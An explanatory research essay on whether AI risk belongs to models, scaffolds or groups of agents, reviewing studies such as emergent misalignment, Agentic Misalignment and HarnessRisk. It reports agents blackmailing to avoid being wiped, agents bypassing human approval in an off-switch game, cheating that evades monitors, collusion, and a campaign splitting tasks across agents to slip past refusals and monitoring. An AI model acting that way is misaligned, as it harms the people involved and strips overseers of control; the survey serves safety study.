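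A model trained only on programs with security holes that the assistant never mentions gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed such programs with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o on the result. Even when insecure programs made up 90% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The figure was 25% when the prompt also told the model to format its answer as Python code. In a separate experiment, models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct could still misbehave when the prompt was related to code.

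The triggers can be harmless in themselves. Another model was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

These were small, artificial experiments, and the usual remedies did reduce misconduct overall. But the results are a problem for anyone who wants to certify a model by itself. An instruction to put answers into a code template is the sort of thing a scaffold adds to a prompt. A developer could test the bare model, find no misconduct, and sell it to a company whose scaffold includes the trigger in every message. Only a test of the configured system would reveal the flaw, even though the flaw is in the weights.

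Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling that permission could trigger the misconduct again, even when the prompts meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. Jose and Stastny's models learned by reinforcement instead, so it isn't clear how much of their protection would remain under such prompts.

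### Good conduct can carry over too

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough for chatbots but not for agents, some of which resorted to blackmail in simulated office scenarios. This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning that a bare model's answers may not reflect how an agent behaves.

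But the most effective remedy was also a set of chats. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios much like the test, in which the assistant declined to misbehave. This only reduced its average rate of misconduct across three tests from 22% to 15%. They then trained it on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant in these conversations uses no tools and faces no temptation of its own. This training reduced the rate to about 1%, and the model also did better on a broader audit than models trained on near-copies of the test.

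This result is hard to explain if a model has only separate habits for separate settings, because advice given to other people changed what the model did when it had the tools and the opportunity. However, the tests were simulated, and the conduct still varied with the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Companies often rename the assistants they build on someone else's model, so even this small choice may affect how the assistant behaves.

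Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements survived later reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the later training rewards the model for breaking its rules. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, a written constitution that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way. Halfway through this second stage, the models taught the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model given the same rewards. By the end of the stage, there was little difference.

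Rewarding the models for cheating on programming tasks had a more mixed effect. The models with the constitution still learned to cheat on programming, but they kept some of their good conduct elsewhere, and continued to cheat less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike those in the training.

The constitution also changed how the models misbehaved. In 92% of their harmful answers to disguised requests, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because the object was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. Automated monitors also caught a smaller share of these models' cheating on programming tasks. Training that lowers a model's rate of misconduct can therefore also lower the share that a check stops. This undermines the earlier table, which treats the two numbers as separate, and a company that measured them separately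 would overestimate its safety.

The two studies disagree about how much it helps to give a model reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action alone. Khursheed and colleagues gave different models the same rules with different justifications, or none, and saw little difference. Their model was small, and one of their justifications derived every rule from American interests, so their result may not apply to larger models given better reasons.

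### Whether a claim about the model is already a claim about its environment

All these findings face the same objection. Describing a disposition requires naming its trigger, and triggers such as "when the prompt resembles code" describe a scaffold and an environment. Someone who favours analysing the system could conclude that every claim about the model is actually a claim about a system.

The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A claim about a model can mention an environment without being about any actual deployment, because it only describes what would happen if those conditions arose. Similarly, saying that salt dissolves in water and sand doesn't mentions water, but describes a difference between salt and sand. An experimenter can establish that difference by putting both in the same water. Jose and Stastny did the equivalent when they gave identical tests to models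 with different training.

The objection is stronger when the aim is to predict behaviour. "Soluble in water" is useful because people know what water is and can usually tell when it is present. The conditions for a model's misconduct may be as odd as a fishing trip or a formatting instruction, and nobody has a complete list of them, so a developer can be right that the weights contain a harmful tendency and still not know which customers it will affect.

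The developer of a model and the company that deploys it in an agent each lack information that the other has. The developer can compare versions of the model and change the weights, but doesn't see most of the prompts that customers' scaffolds will build. The deploying company knows those prompts and what the agent's account can reach, but usually can't retrain the model or find out what was in its training data. To estimate the rate of harm in a deployment, someone has to combine how the model behaves under each condition with how often each condition occurs there. The developer is better placed to measure the model's behaviour, and the deploying company to measure how often the conditions occur.

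## The case for analysing groups of agents

Analysts of the model and analysts of the system usually examine one agent at a time. Others argue that a single agent is too small a unit once agents pass work to one another. Their central claim is that safety often doesn't compose, meaning that a group may lack a safety property that every member has, or have a dangerous ability that no member has. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson adds that many current methods of testing, monitoring and aligning agents won't work for groups without changes.

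In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a hacking group used Claude to divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and assigned them to separate Claude agents. This got the work past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from missing context applies within this group of agents, since no agent doing one of the tasks was given the whole plan.

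A systems analyst could reply that one group of hackers ran all the agents, so the agents formed a single large system. Leveson's example of two trains on one track already shows that inspecting parts separately can miss a danger. The third position adds most when the agents belong to different people. Zhu and Cai's formula has one user or institution, U, and anyone else's agents are part of the environment. But those agents react to what the agent being analysed does, and its owner usually can't inspect or change them.

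### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each rule works well among drivers who share it, but in simulated traffic the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

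Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that they could all have improved on. In the GovSim benchmark, agents share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and each gains by taking more than its share. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

Collusion is cooperation between parties that are supposed to compete. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose by 28% after the stations adopted them, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. The case shows that software can learn to collude, but these algorithms were not language models, so it doesn't show how readily current agents would.

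Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, because an agent may serve its own goal better by taking more or by keeping prices high.

### A shared preference that single agents didn't show

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) tested whether a group can acquire a bias that its members lack. Each group had 24 agents, all using the same model. In each round, two agents drawn at random each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds, but its prompt described a two-player game and didn't mention a larger group.

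With all four models, groups of agents settled on a single letter. The groups chose some letters far more often than others, even when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2, which had shown no significant preference when choosing with an empty memory. In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, none of the four models had a significant preference at the start, but every group leaned towards one letter.

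The results for Llama 3.1 show how the lean towards M developed. Its agents chose M 50.8% of the time in the first round, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third. By the third round, they were reacting differently to equivalent histories. After failing to match twice, agents that had played M and then Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. Later rounds amplified the difference because agents met more and more partners who already favoured M.

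The bias was therefore in how the model responded to particular memories. A tester could have found it with a single agent by supplying the right history, but would have needed to know which histories to try. Running the group produces those histories.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the models may only be repeating what they learned about such games from published research. Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models, most of which identified a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery and colleagues, 2025) answers that agents who stuck to their first success would have left the group divided, since different pairs succeed with different letters. It adds that some Llama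 3.1 groups abandoned a letter they had all agreed on for the one the model favoured, which does not follow from any textbook strategy.

The objection weakens the claim that conventions arose spontaneously more than it weakens the finding about bias. A company that deploys a group of agents has the same problem whether their shared preference came from published research or from somewhere else. The larger limitation is that a preference for M over Q is harmless, and the experiment doesn't show that harmful preferences spread the same way.

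### Agents that would each wait for approval

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that agents can each be corrigible alone but not when they are together. They proved this for idealised agents that maximise their expected payoff, and didn't test it on language models.

They start from an existing game with one agent, which can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Acting gives both the agent and the person a payoff u, and switching off gives them 0. The agent is unsure what u is, but the person knows, so waiting gives the person a chance to block a harmful action. The person sometimes makes mistakes, though, and approves the action with probability

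e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is willing to wait when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent will therefore wait if it is unsure enough about the payoff, go ahead without asking if it is confident the action is good, and switch itself off if it is confident the action is bad. When σ and β are both 1, the threshold is 0.5.

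Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents that each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If the other campaign were certain not to run, each agent would wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 to it and launching is worth 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint payoff is 0.4 times the first campaign's payoff plus 0.6 times the second's. The table gives the first agent's expected payoff, then the second's.

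| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The first agent does better by launching, whether the second launches or waits. If the first agent waited, the manager could choose to run only the second agent's campaign, which the first expects to lose money. Once the first agent launches, the second does better by launching too. Both bypass the manager, although each would have expected a better result if both had waited.

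Corrigibility does compose if the payoff from two actions together is the sum of their separate payoffs, because the other agent's action then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options. A small departure from additivity can break this. Suppose running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would wait if it were alone. If it expects the other campaign to run, launching its own adds 0.55, which is over the threshold, so it launches without asking.

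These agents choose at the same time and can't communicate, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that communication could make the problem better or worse. The agents are also corrigible only because they expect to do better by waiting, so the proof doesn't cover a model trained to defer even when it expects to do better by acting.

An easier remedy for the marketing firm is to remove both agents' ability to launch without approval. This is harder when the agents have different owners. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose cyber-defence systems would each wait for approval if the other were switched off. But if each system expects the other to act without approval, both do. If one nation removed its own system's ability to act without approval, the other system would do best to wait too, and both nations would gain. But the first nation can't control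 the other system, and would be worse off if that system acted anyway.

### One agent compared with an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested non-composition on language models. The researchers gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to an "AI organization", a team of agents that all used the same model but had different roles. In ten tasks, a consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers modelled these tasks on real cases in which US regulators acted against a company, such as a lender that had charged some borrowers unfairly in pursuit of profit. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

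With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than the single agent on business goals and worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, a language model graded ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, using principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The single agent's average was 2.92 points higher. It also refused more tasks, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from organisations gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agent's.

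Transcripts show how this happened. Managers divided up the work, and agents given narrow tasks, such as financial projections, completed them without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored those emails and then left the agents out of later ones. Review didn't reliably help either. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

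Shen and colleagues varied the size, structure and roles of 90 consultancies, and the gap in ethics scores between a single agent and the organisation didn't depend strongly on any of these. Changing the model had a much larger effect. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, the single agent and the organisation improved by the same amount, so the gap remained at 0.142. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, but one had low ethics scores even as a single agent, and the other had difficulty following the organisation's procedures.

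The loss of ethics therefore depends on the combination of model and group. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers should test organisations separately, and the news task supports this conclusion, since a test of the newer model alone would have shown only the improvement. The other two settings are good evidence for analysing the model, because a new model nearly closed the gap without any change to how the agents worked together.

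### General intelligence from a network

Groups may also have abilities that their members lack. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents. They think cost will favour this, because a business rarely needs the most powerful model for every job and can use cheaper, specialised models instead.

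Their example is a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. This shows how agents can combine skills, but it is weak evidence that the job needs a group. A coding agent such as Codex can already search the web and run programs, so one agent might do all four parts. Anderson also cites an Anthropic result in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent ones for the same amount of text processed, but expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where speed matters.

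A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, and no single company would have it in a laboratory to test. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore monitor the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and look for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. They would also confine agents to controlled markets with rules for transactions, records that auditors can check, and reputations that agents can lose. They present these measures as an addition to safeguards on each agent. Patchwork AGI is a hypothesis, and they offer no experiment that shows general intelligence arising from groups of agents.

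### Whether following others is a trait of the model

Someone who favours analysing the model can accept all this evidence and still argue that training gave the model a disposition to follow or help other agents. OpenAI's account of the agents that broke into Hugging Face supports this argument. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to one another.

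Anderson's second example comes from Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between agents that run businesses. In it, Claude lied to rivals, threatened them and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. The misconduct required other agents, but Anthropic removed it by changing the model's training.

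The reply is right that training can cause or fix some group failures, but it is less clear what developers should train for. An agent that defers readily to others is easier to draw into collusion, while one that holds firmly to its own task may come into conflict with agents that have different tasks and be harder for people to correct. The right amount of deference depends on the group, and a developer often doesn't know which groups its model will join.

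Groups can also fail when no agent in them has a bad disposition. An assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can decide later, may be doing what the user wants. If thousands of assistants do this, nobody else can get a table. Nothing was wrong with either of the two driving models. Retraining one to pull over to the other side would help only if its developer knew which rule the other model followed and the other developer didn't also retrain its model to switch sides at the same time.

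## Whether a model's safety scores hold when the scaffold changes

The three positions predict different results when a researcher moves a model to another scaffold. If the model's dispositions largely determine what happens, its safety scores and its rank among other models should stay about the same. Rank matters more to a company choosing a model, because a scaffold that lowered every score by ten points would not change the choice. On the systems view, which *Boiling the Frog* adopts, scores should shift with the scaffold, and ranks may too. People who study groups would expect further changes when a scaffold adds other agents, even copies of the same model.

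### Six models, used directly and in three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested these predictions on six leading models as they stood in February 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Gringras preregistered the experiment, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. This matters because safety tests can be scored and combined in many defensible ways, and a researcher who chose among them afterwards could get almost any result. Gringras departed from the plan in places, for instance by adding Mistral and by replacing a set of questions that turned out not to test safety, and logged the changes.

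Each model answered up to 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, for example when a passage doesn't say which of two people did something. TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A third set, drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench, mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only sound alarming, and penalises a model for refusing the harmless ones. The last set tests sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The user reveals an opinion, and the model fails if it picks the matching answer.

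Each model answered every question directly, in a single call, and then again through three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model reason, call a tool and read the result, for up to five rounds.
- The critic scaffold has a second copy of the model review the answer for errors, bias and unsafe content, after which the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call of the model (a "worker"), and has a final call combine the answers.

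The study scored 60,112 answers after exclusions. The models answered safely 75.9% of the time when used directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat any difference within 2 percentage points as too small to matter, and both ReAct and the critic met that standard. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

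The critic had a small effect on average, but it raised scores on TruthfulQA by about 4 points and lowered them on BBQ by more than 7. The loss on BBQ came from questions where the passage contained the answer. Accuracy on those questions fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the reviewer's instructions can cause losses like this. Gringras ran the models through chains of four calls, varying only how forcefully the instructions asked for a check. With minimal instructions, no model's BBQ score moved by more than 4 points. With a forceful demand to look for bias, all six scores fell, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral, and the models more often replied that the passage didn't contain the answer, even when it did. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although the model had arguably become more cautious. A similar demand to look for misconceptions raised all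 six scores on TruthfulQA.

### The missing answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras inspected a sample of the prompts and found signs of the options in 75 of the 150 that asked for a question to be split, but in only 8 of the 423 sent to workers. The final call included the full question again, along with the workers' answers, which had mostly been produced without the options.

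To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into the workers' prompts and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. Opus had answered 189 of them safely when used directly and 157 through map-reduce. Restoring the options raised that to 186. It also recovered 40% to 66% of the loss for GPT-5.2, Mistral and DeepSeek, but none of Llama 4's smaller loss. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction.

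Map-reduce can keep the answer options. In a small comparison using DeepSeek and 50 BBQ questions, a version from the software library LangChain, in which the workers see the original question, lost 4 points, while Gringras's own version lost 28.

Much of the 7.3-point drop therefore reflects a change in the question the workers received, and is little evidence that the models' values changed. But a company using the scaffold would still get worse answers, and the fault is realistic. The agent that deleted another team's folder because its scaffold had dropped the word "shared" from a summary would have failed in the same way. Tests of the model alone would miss this fault, as the systems view predicts.

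A test's format can matter as much as the scaffold. When Gringras removed the options from a sample of sycophancy questions and let the models answer freely, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. The top-ranked model also changed, from GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice version to Opus on the open one. A language model graded the open answers and a fixed rule graded the multiple-choice ones, so part of the gap may come from the grading. Either way, a model's rank on one version of a test is weak evidence of a lasting disposition.

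### One scaffold, opposite effects

The study's clearest interaction effect is on sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion. It leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because an older Gemini model answered these questions by mistake.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
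| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

Map-reduce appears to do almost nothing on average, raising the combined score by 0.4 points. But Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. The interaction between these two models and the scaffold is the difference between the two changes:

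(32.2 − 49.0) − (29.8 − 11.0) = −35.6 points

This figure would be zero if the scaffold had the same effect on every model. Map-reduce is harmful with Opus and a large improvement with Llama 4, but a company that read only the average would conclude that it is harmless and miss both effects.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. When they repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions, the final answer was more likely to agree with the user. Opus's sub-questions repeated these details on half the items, and Llama 4's on about a quarter. The repetition may cause the agreement, but Gringras didn't vary what the sub-questions contained, and the items that lead a model to mention politics may also be the ones on which it is most inclined to agree.

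The table also contains some support for the model view. The five models keep exactly the same order when used directly, with ReAct and with the critic. Only map-reduce disturbs it, moving Opus from first place to third. On all four benchmarks combined, Opus stays ahead of the other four models in every set-up, although its lead over the nearest of them shrinks from 11.8 points when used directly to 1.8 under map-reduce. (Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus, which could have favoured it in ways that are hard to detect. Without Opus, map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points.)

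### What a share of variance can show

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor accounts for. The scaffold accounts for 0.5%, the model for 1.5%, and the interaction between them for another 0.5%. The benchmark accounts for 15.1%, about 33 times as much as the scaffold, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. For example, models used directly passed 90.8% of BBQ questions and 33.8% of the sycophancy ones. The interaction between model and benchmark accounts for 1.9%, and the interaction between scaffold and benchmark for 1.5%. Most of the rest is variation among individual answers from the same model, on the same benchmark, in the same scaffold.

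The 0.5% share of variance and the 7.3-point drop are nearly the same finding on two scales. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and about 74% were safe, so the total variance is roughly 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. The average rates for the four set-ups (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of only about 0.0009, which is about 0.5% of the total. A scaffold can therefore cause one extra failure in every 14 questions and still account for a share of the variance that looks negligible. The gap between the best and worst set-up was much larger for DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, at 47.5 points.

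The shares also depend on which scaffolds and models the researcher compared. Two of Gringras's three scaffolds gave results close to direct use on average, and including more scaffolds that lose information would have raised the scaffold's share. All six models came from leading developers, and adding a carelessly trained one could have raised the model's share.

The measured interaction between a model and a harness can depend on which other models are in the comparison. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on ordinary tasks in seven harnesses and measured how far each pairing's score departed from what the averages for that model and that harness would predict. GLM-5.3-Flash did 4.62 points better than predicted in the harness Goose, but only 1.92 points better when a different model was left out of the comparison, even though neither GLM-5.3-Flash nor Goose had changed.

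A share of variance therefore describes one set of tests. It can show that an average obscures differences, as the interactions do here, but it can't show what fraction of the harm in real deployments comes from models. Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined safety score would rank the models on other scaffolds and benchmarks, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The estimate was 0.25, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88. Five models were too few to establish whether a general ranking exists.

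A more important limitation for agents is that all four benchmarks grade what a model writes, and none gave it anything to delete, send or spend. The ReAct scaffold offered only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of their ReAct runs. The finding that ReAct makes little difference is therefore weak evidence about a coding agent with a shell and someone's credentials.

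### Refusing in chat and complying as an agent

Reports from 2024 and 2025 found that models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. Developers have since replaced those models. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested whether four newer GPT models show the same gap. They put 50 harmful chemistry requests to each model, both alone and in five harnesses built for scientific work. They made each request three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful.

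When the researchers made the requests plainly, without trying to trick the model, GPT-5.2 alone failed on 2% of them. It failed on 20% in the ChemToolAgent harness, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. But in STELLA it failed no more often than it did alone, so the gap depends on the harness.

A scaffold's effect also depends on the model. DrugAgent raised the failure rate by 70 points for GPT-5.2, 46 for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and not at all for GPT-6-Luna. None of the five harnesses raised GPT-6-Luna's rate on plain requests. This fits the view that the model is the right unit of analysis, since refusals that once disappeared in some scaffolds now seem to persist in them. Lee and colleagues didn't investigate the reason, and they point out that technical errors can also keep an agent from giving a harmful answer. They also don't know which part of a harness weakens refusals, because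 the harnesses differ in instructions, tools and number of calls at the same time.

### Tests in which agents act

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) gave agents a real command line, file system and web browser inside a sealed environment, along with simulated colleagues and customers. Its 356 tasks include some with an openly malicious user and others where the user means well but the easiest way to do the job is unsafe. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to publish the company's private code, and several models did so.

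In one study, seven models ran in the same scaffold, OpenHands, so the differences between their scores come from the models. Among the tasks in which a model got far enough to face the risk, the share with unsafe behavior ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini. The two Claude models and GPT-5 were clearly safer than the other four. The study can't show whether that order would hold in another scaffold.

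The ranking also changes with how the researchers measure safety. The figures above come from a language model that read each agent's reasoning and actions and counted unsafe attempts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also used fixed rules to check what damage each agent had left behind. By that measure, o3-mini was the safest of the seven, at 32%, and GPT-5 the least safe, at 52%. A less capable agent may try to do something harmful and fail, which is a bad sign about its model but leaves no damage. Someone studying a model's dispositions would want the first measure, while a company assessing its current set-up might care more about the second.

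Claude Sonnet 3.7's propensity to act unsafely also depended heavily on the situation. It acted unsafely in 30% of tasks when the user was openly malicious and in 86% when the user meant well. Its training had apparently taught it to refuse bad requests but not to take care over innocent ones.

Two studies of simulated household robots varied the scaffold. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine agent designs, each with several models, on 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. It concluded that agent design affected safety more than the choice of model. On one set of long tasks with a safety condition, such as turning off a burner soon after using it, designs running on GPT-4 finished safely between 2% and 70% of the time, and the best one had an added memory module. *SafeMind* (2025) compared designs that all ran on GPT-4o, and its own design had an average safety rate 24.5%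 higher than ReAct's.

This supports the systems view, but less strongly than it appears to, because none of the models was good at recognising danger, which left little room for the choice of model to matter. Even the most cautious design refused only 10% of clearly described hazardous tasks. Some designs also scored as low-risk because they were incompetent. CoELA, for example, refused none of those tasks but brought about the dangerous result in only 16% of them, which Yin and colleagues attribute to poor planning. A better model in the same design might have made the robot more dangerous.

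*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison because it tests four models in each of three harnesses, with agents acting on simulated accounts and services. Each of the 128 cases pairs an ordinary job with a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent has to handle. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded, so lower is better.

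| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |

The models' rates range from 24% to 67% when averaged over the harnesses, and the harnesses' rates range from 33% to 55% when averaged over the models. The model accounts for about two thirds of the variation among the twelve rates, the harness for just under a fifth, and the interaction between them for the rest. These shares are much larger than Gringras's because each rate averages hundreds of runs, which removes most of the variation between individual cases. They depend as much as Gringras's do on which models and harnesses the researchers picked.

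The scaffold's effect differs enough between models to matter in practice. Moving from OpenClaw to Hermes cut GLM-5.2's attack success rate by 31 percentage points and raised DeepSeek's by 11. GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw also identified a security risk in 92% of its runs, yet the attack succeeded in 55% of them, so a test of whether the model can spot an attack would have been a poor predictor of what the agent did.

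Some of the ranking carries over between harnesses. Kimi K2.6 was the worst model in all three, though only narrowly in Hermes, so a company that avoided it based on any one test would have been right. A test in one harness is less reliable for choosing the best model. MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes, but in Nanobot its rate of successful attacks was about twice that of GLM-5.2.

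## What simulated misalignment scenarios show about the source of risk

Scaffold experiments change the software around a model, while other experiments keep the software simple and change the situation. In the latter, researchers give an agent an ordinary job in an invented workplace, with a motive and an opportunity to cause harm that nobody requested, and count how often it does so. They call this behavior misalignment, meaning that it departs from what the model's developers and users intend for reasons other than lack of skill.

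The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Aengus Lynch, then a PhD student, and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025.

### The blackmail scenario

The agent handles email for a fictional company and can send messages without approval. It starts with a harmless goal, which in one version is to serve American interests. While reading the inbox, it learns that new leaders have changed the company's priorities and that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe the agent at five o'clock. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair. In transcripts that Kutasov and colleagues published, the agent has few alternatives left. The chief executive has endorsed the wipe, a colleague has already tried and failed to persuade them, and the agent has no access to any technical system except email.

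According to Fortune (2025), the researchers built the test so that the model's only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, some models leaked confidential material to competitors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same models score well on ordinary safety tests and misbehaved only once they had autonomy and conflicting goals.

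### A shared tendency or a forced choice

Someone who favours analysing the model can point out that several companies trained these models separately, yet the models did the same thing in the same situation. That suggests the models share a disposition, perhaps because they all learned from much the same human writing.

Someone who favours analysing the system can use the same figures to argue the opposite. If almost any model blackmails Kyle, the choice of model hardly matters, and the researchers have mainly measured the effect of their scenario. The agent could have accepted the wipe, but blackmail was the only way left to keep pursuing the goal in its prompt.

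Agreement between models doesn't show whether a shared disposition or a coercive scenario caused the behavior, because either would produce it. To separate the two, researchers have to vary either the model or the scenario while holding the other constant.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic think that Claude 4's safety training didn't cover situations like the blackmail scenario, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. To test this, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. On this account, the tendency is in the weights, but only a situation that resembles fiction brings it out. The original rates would then be a poor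 guide to how the same models behave in an office where events don't resemble a dramatic story.

### The comparison with ape language research

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that much of this research can't support strong claims in either direction. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and they write about scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals.

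They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers treated moments like this as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it, and funding for the field collapsed.

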